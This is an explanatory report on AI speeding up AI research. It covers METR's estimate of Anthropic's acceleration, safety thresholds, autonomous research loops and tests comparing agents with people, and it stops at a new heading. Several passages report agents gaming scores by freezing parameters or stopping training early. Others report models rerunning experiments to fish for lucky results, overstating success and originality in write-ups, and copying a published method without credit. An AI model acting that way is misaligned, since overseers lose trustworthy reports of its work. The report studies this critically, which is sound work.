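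The cut-off between levels also affects how one reads the rise. If more than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above and 26% is at level 4, then roughly two thirds is at level 3, one step below the cut-off. A modest improvement in a model could move much of this work to level 4 at once, which may partly explain why the figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's data has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The trend may slow well before then, because the last tasks to reach level 4 are likely to be those that depend most on judgement.

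In the same post, Anthropic published figures on how it oversees its agents. In August a monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. This low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses actions it should block. Other monitors review finished work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people look at the 50 or so with the highest priority. Engineers also supervise their own agents, but AI already does nearly all of the company-wide reviewing.

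### Why not ask the researchers?

A company could ask its researchers how much faster AI makes them. The standard reason for distrusting their answers is METR's trial of experienced open-source developers, who did some tasks with AI tools and some without between February and June 2025. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took them about 20% longer with it.

Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is not good evidence about agents in late 2026. It still shows that developers' estimates of AI's benefit can be far too high, and that they can even be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, and concludes that it gives an unreliable signal. By then many developers no longer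 wanted to work without AI. One admitted to holding back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand (METR, 2026). If the tasks where AI helps most never enter the experiment, the measured benefit comes out too low, so METR can no longer rely on its best tool for correcting developers' self-estimates.

Companies still use surveys. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because too few people had taken part, the questions were leading, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

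It is also unclear what people mean when they say that AI makes them "four times as productive", as Anthropic's staff did of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one strict meaning, under which the company would be equally happy to give up all AI help if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic had such a speed-up. Someone who writes four times as much code, but thinks and attends meetings at the old speed, might still honestly report being four times as productive.

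According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI instead asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. The question makes people compare AI with something they value, although the trade was hypothetical. OpenAI's interviews were more informative about where ideas came from. Researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped to produce key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, agents have begun to help design research as well as carry it out.

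### Are the models improving faster?

If AI is speeding up research, new models should also improve faster than before. To check this, a developer needs a single score that it can compare across years, even though older benchmarks become too easy and new ones replace them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a method from exam design called item response theory. In its usual form, each model has an ability θ and each benchmark has a difficulty b, and the chance of success is

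P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Because the method places models and benchmarks on one scale, a model can get a score without taking every test. Anthropic has an internal version, known as AECI. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it. The second slope divided by the first is the acceleration.

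Google DeepMind reported no clear acceleration. In its October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, the company said the share of code changes that AI made autonomously had risen from 7.5% to 11.9%, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon itself scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment, Decrypt reported that month. The 11.9% is not comparable with Anthropic's 26%, which is a share of research tasks, weighted by time. On either measure, people still did most of the directing.

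About six weeks later, Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's head, credited recursive self-improvement, in his broad sense of AI helping scientists to build the next model, as a major factor in its recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October report, but both could be true. AI help could be a major factor in progress without speeding it up if it only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new gains. The gains may also have come after the report. The October report is the better evidence because it rests on something Google DeepMind measured, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure to support his remark, which he made in an interview. An updated index covering November would show whether anything had changed.

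### METR's outside check of Anthropic

The fullest test of acceleration so far comes from METR, an outside organization. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

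METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The AECI slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

The estimate depends a good deal on choices in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more to benchmarks. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had been steady except for one jump, with Mythos. Adding unreleased internal models makes that argument much harder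 to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so an outsider with only public data would have underestimated the acceleration.

A general index may also be a poor measure of research ability. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2". Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have built Model 2 specifically for internal research. If so, the index would reflect little of what made it useful.

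### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's guess is about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models themselves, did not explain the acceleration.

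In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, works out what a doubling would imply for the researchers. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two thirds of the original growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

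Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' labour and from the computing power that runs their experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement goes up with the square root of labour:

rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

A company would need four to nine times the labour to go two to three times as fast with the same experiment compute. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times the labour, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models. The two figures are surprisingly close, but Cotra's rests on a chain of assumptions, and Anthropic's relies on staff estimating their own speed-up, which misled the developers in METR's 2025 study.

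Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. When a company's researchers become more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments, because they have more ideas to test. This experiment compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a formula close to Cotra's, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples effective labour and the company quadruples its experiment compute to match, progress becomes four times as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 2.1 times as fast, and the extra compute accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.9. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic is below 50%.

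Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly led to that part of the speed-up too. But the distinction still matters to anyone who wants to slow AI development, because governments can limit computing power more easily than how researchers use a model.

METR's full reasons for the 80% are not public. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out details that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz says the redactions cover METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow research down. METR had the right to say that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, and it published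 a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but they have to rely on METR's account of what caused it and whether it will continue. METR has earned some trust by publishing findings that were awkward for Anthropic. Still, it says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so it matters more that nobody else can examine it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the broader complaint that public knowledge of automated AI R&D depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information" from companies.

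### When the target is also a danger sign

Developers' safety policies treat the same ability that developers aim for as a risk. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. Developers therefore have mixed incentives when they report how much they have automated, because a high figure indicates both progress and greater risk.

According to Cotra, Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress." Progress must be at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated AI R&D caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

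In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic placed itself just below this line, writing that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to register further improvement. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

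METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

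The evidence supports Anthropic's "may" better than Cotra's conclusion. METR's estimate of 1.9 is effectively two, but the full range is 1.1 to 2.9. If Tadepalli is right, the second part of the threshold is also in doubt, because more computing power for experiments would account for much of the speed-up. With this much uncertainty, Anthropic cannot use a threshold of exactly twofold to decide when to act unless it also has a rule for estimates close to two.

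In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a "High" threshold at AI that helps every researcher, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. Its "Critical" threshold was fully automated AI R&D, which would be indicated by either a research agent better than any human scientist or several months in which each new generation of models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set one threshold at AI that makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and a higher one at AI that can fully automate the work of any of the company's AI research teams at a similar cost.

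OpenAI's two targets roughly match its framework's two thresholds for self-improvement. A research intern for everyone is close to the "High" threshold, which describes a capable assistant for everyone, and a good enough automated AI researcher would reach the "Critical" threshold. When OpenAI announced in September that it had built the intern, it mentioned the framework only in connection with cyberattacks. It did not say whether the intern had reached the "High" threshold for self-improvement, although it could use much of the same evidence to judge whether it had met the target and the threshold.

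## How is a system built to collaborate different from one built to work alone?

A system built to work alone needs some way to tell good results from bad without asking anyone. One built to collaborate can leave much of that judgement to a person, but it has to give that person enough information to judge the results, and it has to change course when told to.

### The autonomous research loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, drew wide attention with autoresearch, a small program in which an AI agent improves the training of a language model overnight with nobody watching. According to *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), the program has three important files. A person writes the agent's instructions in one of them. Another prepares the data and never changes, so that experiments remain comparable. The third holds the training code, and it is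 the only file the agent may edit. The agent repeats these steps:

1. Propose: it reads the code and the earlier results and thinks of a change, such as a wider network.
2. Write: it edits the training code.
3. Run: it trains the model for five minutes.
4. Score: a program that the agent cannot edit measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen.
5. Keep or discard: if the score is better than the best so far, the change stays. Otherwise the agent goes back to the previous version.
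6. Repeat: it records the outcome and starts again.

The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the unseen text, so lower is better. It does not depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, which lets the agent change the model's architecture and still compare results fairly (techntrek, 2026).

Karpathy left the agent running for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). The same changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Only one experiment in 35 helped, which would discourage most researchers, but each took five minutes, so 35 took about three hours.

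Designers of such loops take steps to keep people out of them. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which applies the method to medical AI, the written instructions forbid the agent to pause and ask whether it should continue, and direct it to "think harder" if it runs out of ideas. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), an agent that stops early automatically receives the message "Continue."

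### Where the loop came from

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator, which people have to supply, scores each new version. The best versions become the starting points for further changes.

The AI Scientist, from 2024, covers more of the research process, from generating an idea to writing a paper about the results. Jakob Foerster helped create it the year before he and Weston argued for co-improvement. They now contrast their proposal with such systems, which they think speed up the production of papers when the aim should be better research. A program can also measure a paper's quality much less reliably than an algorithm's speed.

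*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Carnegie Mellon University that keeps the loop of running and scoring experiments but does not write papers. Its agents had three tasks: make a language model of at most 16 megabytes predict text better after ten minutes of training, raise a small language model's benchmark score within a fixed training time, and train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible. People fixed the tasks, the scoring and each agent's speciality before a run, then made no choices until it ended.

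The agents submitted 1,197 trials, of which 45 produced changes they kept, 592 ran properly but didn't help, and 560 crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. Text prediction improved by 0.81%, the benchmark score rose by 38.7%, and the image classifier trained 4.59% faster.

Every agent could read a shared record of earlier hypotheses, code changes, scores and crashes. Ning and colleagues tested the record's effect by running 200 trials of the text-prediction task without it. The agents found 3 improvements, compared with 16 in the first 200 trials of the main run. An example from the benchmark task shows how the record helped. An agent that specialised in speed replaced a slow part of the model's attention code. Later agents saw in the record that runs now finished early and used the spare time to train on more text, which raised the score.

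Working in parallel also helped. Ten specialist agents completed 18.15 trials an hour, compared with 2.26 for a single agent. This was about 80% of the speed that ten fully independent agents would have reached. Waiting for shared machines and files accounted for the shortfall.

Ning and colleagues say that the agents combined and transferred known techniques but proposed nothing as new as the original Transformer.

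### Why the score has to come first

The keep-or-discard step only works if every trial is scored by the same test. If a team changed how it scored results after 300 trials, the agents could no longer compare new results with old ones. The score also has to arrive quickly, or the loop will complete too few rounds for the agents to learn from. Finally, the agents must not be able to tamper with the score. In the image task, a separate script timed each run, because an agent that controlled the clock could have reported a shorter time.

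Karpathy claims that a group of agents can handle any measure that can be evaluated efficiently, or that has an efficient stand-in, such as training a smaller network. The main weakness is the stand-in. Suppose the team in the maths project sets up a loop that searches for the best filter for near-copies and scores each one by how well a small model then does on the new maths problems. The loop could try hundreds of filters in a few nights, but it might keep one that scored well by luck or that helps only small models. And if the real problem were wrong answers in the training data, a loop allowed to edit only the filter would never reveal it.

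Agents also find ways to raise a score without doing the work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's observation that, in a speed contest for training a model, agents froze some of the model's parameters or stopped training the moment it reached the target. METR needed the person who runs the contest to separate these brittle gains from real ones. So even a well-defined score only postponed the need for a person's judgement until the end, when someone had to work out what the agents had done.

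### What a collaborative system has to do

Weston and Foerster list the research activities that people and AI should share: identifying problems, creating benchmarks, generating ideas and methods, designing and running experiments, and analysing errors. The list also includes safety and alignment, the design of computing systems, putting research to use, scientific communication, and group research, in which AI helps several people combine their views. It ends with the overall aim that people and AI both become more capable. An autonomous loop also performs some of these activities, but it can skip everything that exists for another person's benefit. Three of the activities, applied to the maths project, show what it can skip.

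In *problem identification*, people and AI define the goal together, look at current failures and suggest unexplored directions. A researcher might tell the system only that the model's maths has stopped improving. The system should ask what kind of maths matters, since school exams and research proofs call for different data. It could then group the model's mistakes, show examples from each group, and ask whether to test for near-copies, missing topics or wrong answers in the training data, giving the likely cost of each test. The researcher picks one, or sees from the examples that the problem is something else. A loop that runs alone skips this conversation because someone has already chosen its goal.

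In *experiment design*, the system proposes training one model on the full collection and one on the filtered collection, and explains why each needs three repeats. The researcher notices that the filter also removes many easy problems and asks for another comparison, in which the team removes equally easy problems that are not copies. Some runs have already started, so the system has to work out which are still useful, stop the others and revise the plan without losing track of the original question. A collaborative system should be designed to expect several instructions like this partway through its work, which would be interruptions to a loop.

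In *evaluation and error analysis*, the system has to make its results checkable. If it reports a gain of two points, the researcher also needs the score of every repeat, the problems on which the two models gave different answers, and the code to run the comparison again. A complete log would contain all this, but it might be hard to find there. Li and colleagues assembled 169 records of research agents that cheated on their scores. In most of the records, the team had planted the cheating. The median record contained 264 commands, only one of which was part of the cheating.

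Checking is already taking up more of scientists' time. Respondents to *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google survey of over 600 scientists, reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for verification of AI output. The Decoder describes eight projects in which research groups used coding agents to repair or rewrite ageing scientific software, and much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying results. Some products are now designed to make checking easier. Claude Science, an app for scientists that Anthropic (2026) introduced in June, produces what the company calls "auditable artifacts".

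Every question and explanation also takes up the researcher's time. A system that asked permission for each of 700 experiments would be useless, so its designers have to decide which choices it should ask about. Models may not learn when to ask just by getting better at code. Weston and Foerster therefore argue that developers should measure research collaboration as a skill and train for it directly.

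### Training with simulated people

Li, Weston and colleagues at Meta's FAIR laboratory have tried two ways of doing so. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the ones that scored well. The usual training tasks describe the problem completely at the start, but real users leave things out, change their minds and complain when a fix fails.

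Li and colleagues imitate such users with a method they call AutoInteract. A language model learns to play a user from logs of real people using coding agents, and the researchers adjust its instructions until its next message resembles what the real user wrote at the same point. They also write user profiles that vary in expertise, vagueness, wordiness and readiness to object, keeping only combinations they found among real users.

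The simulated user then receives a coding problem, its solution and the tests that a correct answer must pass, and talks to an AI assistant without giving the solution away. It might mention one requirement at the start, add another after seeing some code, and later report a case that fails. Other software checks that the conversation is realistic and suitably hard. A weaker model must pass at most 40% of the tests on average, and a stronger one at least 70%. If a conversation fails these checks, the system revises it up to five times.

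Training starts only after that. The model reads a finished conversation and writes the final reply. For self-contained problems, its reward is the share of tests that the reply passes. For repairs to existing software, the reward is the share of failing tests that the reply makes pass, or zero if it breaks anything that worked before.

The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B, the larger of two open models that Li and colleagues trained. They also trained a copy on the same coding problems, with each problem stated all at once, to separate the effect of conversation from the effect of extra practice.

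| Test | Before training | Trained on complete tasks | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems stated all at once | 60.9% solved | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| Problems revealed over a conversation | 37.2% solved | 38.0% | 50.6% |
| Software repairs with a simulated user | 34.9% solved | 27.1% | 38.5% |
| User's correction effort per repair task | 2.91 | 2.40 | 3.44 |

Training on conversations clearly taught the model to piece together a request that arrives in parts, with no real loss of ability on complete problems. However, correction effort, shown in the bottom row, rose by 18%. This measure counts how often the simulated user had to correct the model, plus a fifth of a point for each gentler nudge. Li and colleagues emphasise that the smaller model needed slightly less correction after training on conversations than after training on complete tasks (6.58 against 6.73), but it needed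 only 3.78 before any training. A model that gets further with a task may give its user more to correct. Even so, the trained models solve more problems but do not yet need less supervision.

This is partly because the reward depends only on whether the final code works. A model that replied with a sensible question would fail every test and get no reward, and a clear explanation gets no more reward than a confusing one. The method directly trains only one of the abilities a collaborator needs, which is taking account of what the person has said so far.

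Li and colleagues modelled the simulated person on users of coding tools, who mostly want software that works, but researchers often don't know what they are looking for. The simulated person has also seen the original solution. It can change a requirement, but the conversation must still end at that solution, so it can never decide halfway through that the team is asking the wrong question. The software-repair test also used a simulated user, so these results do not show how the models would work with real researchers.

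Realism also had a fairly small effect. Without the learned instructions and profiles, the smaller model's average score across the tests fell from 34.0 to 32.0. It fell to 28.2 when the training tasks had no conversation, and to 25.0 when answers were judged by a language model during data preparation instead of by running the tests. The method for teaching collaboration therefore depended most on automatically checking answers, which is also what makes autonomous loops work.

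### Training a model to write clearly

Good writing has no such check. Developers often use a language model as the judge, but Li and colleagues found that these models judge writing poorly. They removed a section from published computer science papers, had models write a replacement, and asked leading models which version was better. The judges chose the AI's version over the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. When they scored each version against a list of criteria written by a model, the AI's version won every time. Training a model to satisfy such a judge would make its writing worse.

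Their solution, reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics, assumes that the published section is the better one and looks for criteria that agree. A language model writes a rubric and then uses it to score both versions. The quantity to increase is

gap = average score of the experts' writing − average score of the AI's writing

A second model examines the cases where the AI's version won and revises the instructions for writing rubrics. Over several rounds, the gap on held-out papers went from −4.2 to +2.76. The early rubrics were long lists of content to cover, so they favoured sections that retold the whole paper. The later ones favoured sections that were selective, concise and kept to their purpose.

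Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, with the rubric score as its reward. As the model improved, they produced new rubrics for its remaining faults and trained it again, keeping a third set for testing only. On a scale where the human original scores 10, the model's lowest score across the three sets rose from 8.1 to 9.6, ahead of every leading model they tested. In a blind comparison, readers preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. The score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 for continuing stories, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for writing Wikipedia sections, well below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the model or the judge they used in training was too weak for that task.

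The readers were the researchers, who judged sections of their own papers. They were experts on the content, but 18 comparisons by the people who developed the method are modest evidence, and they compared the model only with the same model before this training. The rubrics also reward good prose, which is different from helping a colleague find a mistake. A concise, well-organised memo on the maths project could still leave out the spread among the three repeats, even though that spread would give readers reason to doubt the result. To train a model to help readers find mistakes, a developer could reward a memo when its readers catch an error planted in the work.

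### Who decides in practice?

People already work with general-purpose AI, and two large studies describe how they divide decisions with it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

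How much an agent can usefully do alone depends partly on the person directing it. Claude took about ten actions per instruction. It took around 16 when it made most of the planning decisions and eight when the person kept control of execution. An instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to 12. Sessions with at least moderately skilled users reached verified success about twice as often as those with novices.

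These figures describe only people who chose to stay involved, because Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity. The users came from many occupations, so the 70% is not an estimate for AI researchers. Counting decisions, like counting interventions, also gives large and small ones equal weight.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, examined how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more scientific expertise. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (智东西, 2026) gives the breakdown of messages about research ideas. Scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea in 36% of these messages, supplied a specific problem in 35%, and asked it to propose the research question in 23%. So scientists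 sometimes delegate even the choice of question, which defenders of collaboration most want humans to keep.

The follow-up rate is harder to interpret. A scientist may ask for changes because the exchange is going well or because the answer was bad. The answers to the other two thirds of requests include some that were right, some that scientists checked elsewhere and some that nobody checked. In a survey, 45.4% of the scientists who answered named the time spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty. To protect privacy, OpenAI sorted the messages automatically, without anyone reading them. 许 (2026) notes in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that this ruled out any human check of the sorting, and that the participants were already interested in using AI.

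### One model, two designs

In both studies, the software partly determines how the work is divided. ChatGPT normally stops after each answer and waits, so a person has to decide what comes next. If the same model runs in a program that automatically replies "Continue.", the person makes a smaller share of the decisions. Li and colleagues similarly had one model create benchmarks both alone and with different amounts of human direction.

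*Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) notes that in systems built for autonomous research, the surrounding software, or harness, supplies fixed experiment cycles, memory and specialised roles, which makes it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the harness and how much from the model. It is also hard to tell why a collaborative system works well, since a good interface can make up for a model that explains itself badly.

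The design therefore consists mostly of choices people make around the model: what they reward in training, what they test, what the interface shows, and who may decide. The last is the easiest to change. Karpathy expects that in future loops people will "(optionally) contribute on the edges", but a team could require them to contribute by rewriting a few lines of the agent's instructions. Making the agent good at asking would take longer than rewriting its instructions if all its training had rewarded it for finishing alone.

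## Which has produced better research so far?

An ideal experiment would give the same research problem, time and budget to people without AI, agents without people, and people working with agents. The judges would not know whose work they were reading. Each of the main experiments on AI research leaves out at least one of these groups. Most compare agents with people, which shows how close full automation is but not whether the two would do better together. Company records don't provide the missing comparison. OpenAI's counts of interventions, for example, don't show how the same tasks would have ended without help.

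### Earlier comparisons of people, AI and both

Outside AI research, psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments with all three groups. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 of them from January 2020 to June 2023. They compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. To put very different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference by the spread of the scores:

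g = (average score together − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

On average, human-AI combinations did slightly worse than the better of humans alone or AI alone (Hedges' g = −0.23), but better than humans alone (g = 0.64). In many experiments, AI would have done better working alone.

In one of the pooled experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In another, which involved identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Across all the pooled experiments, combining people and AI gained 0.46 on average where people were better alone, and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

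In most of these experiments, people made a decision, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list, with AI systems much weaker than today's agents. People created something in only about a tenth of the experiments. In those, the combinations gained 0.19 on average, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pools 28 studies of creative work with more than 8,000 participants. People who used generative AI produced work that was more creative than that of people who didn't (g = 0.27), while AI alone and people alone were about equal. This supports the more hopeful part of the earlier result but does not overturn the rest, because outperforming people alone is easier than outperforming whichever of people or AI does better alone. Using AI also made people's ideas much less diverse (g = −0.86). That would be a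 drawback in research, where a laboratory learns less if all its teams pursue the same idea.

### Problems with a fixed score

Agents working alone can now beat people by a wide margin at research tasks with a fixed score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, though that is not the most a person could achieve. Anthropic warns that the size of these gains depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

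Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision, in which agents looked for ways for a weaker model to train a stronger one, was closer to ordinary research. The weaker model stands in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance. The ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Anthropic measured how much of the difference each group made up:

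share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. With a hypothetical floor of 60 points and ceiling of 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

The agents ran for 800 hours in total, while two people working normal hours for a week would put in about 80. The researchers might have got much further in ten weeks. But a company can run many agents at once, and the experiment cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 per agent-hour. The difference in hours therefore matters less to a company deciding how to spend its research budget than it would in a contest.

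A more serious weakness is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents came close to the maximum score, but the research was meant to find a way of supervising the models that companies build. The experiment is good evidence that agents can run a project once someone has set the question. It did not test the last step to full automation, because people chose the problem and the scoring.

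Other tests with fixed scores have given similar results. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

It is less clear whether a person still adds anything to an agent's work on such tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight working hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly gave each person either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, which made them 1.8 times as fast. But both groups combined people with AI, so comparing them can't show what the people contributed. If research agents follow the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, a person who overrules the agent at a task where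 it is stronger will tend to make the result worse.

### Inventing a new method

Agents may still lose to human researchers when a task has a fixed score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. The human method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI tested Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, without internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat. The agents had to think of ideas, implement them and analyse the results until they succeeded or gave up.

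On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but Sol's method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, only 15% remained, and Sol seems to have got that by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the ones that scored higher by chance. If a method's score has a standard deviation of one point from run to run, the best of ten identical runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the method's average, even though nothing has improved. The transcripts show that both models recognised the problem and went ahead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better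 checkpoints" (saved copies of the model during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also described their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which reduces the value of having an agent do it.

SDPO is a demanding standard because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had already worked. The comparison leaves out the ideas that other researchers tried and dropped, and a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have failed to match SDPO. The test also covers only one human method so far. It is evidence that agents can't reliably invent a successful new method, but weaker evidence that they are worse at inventing than the average researcher.

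Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which seemed to have memorised SDPO during training. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result, so a shortage of ideas was only part of the problem.

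### Answering an open question

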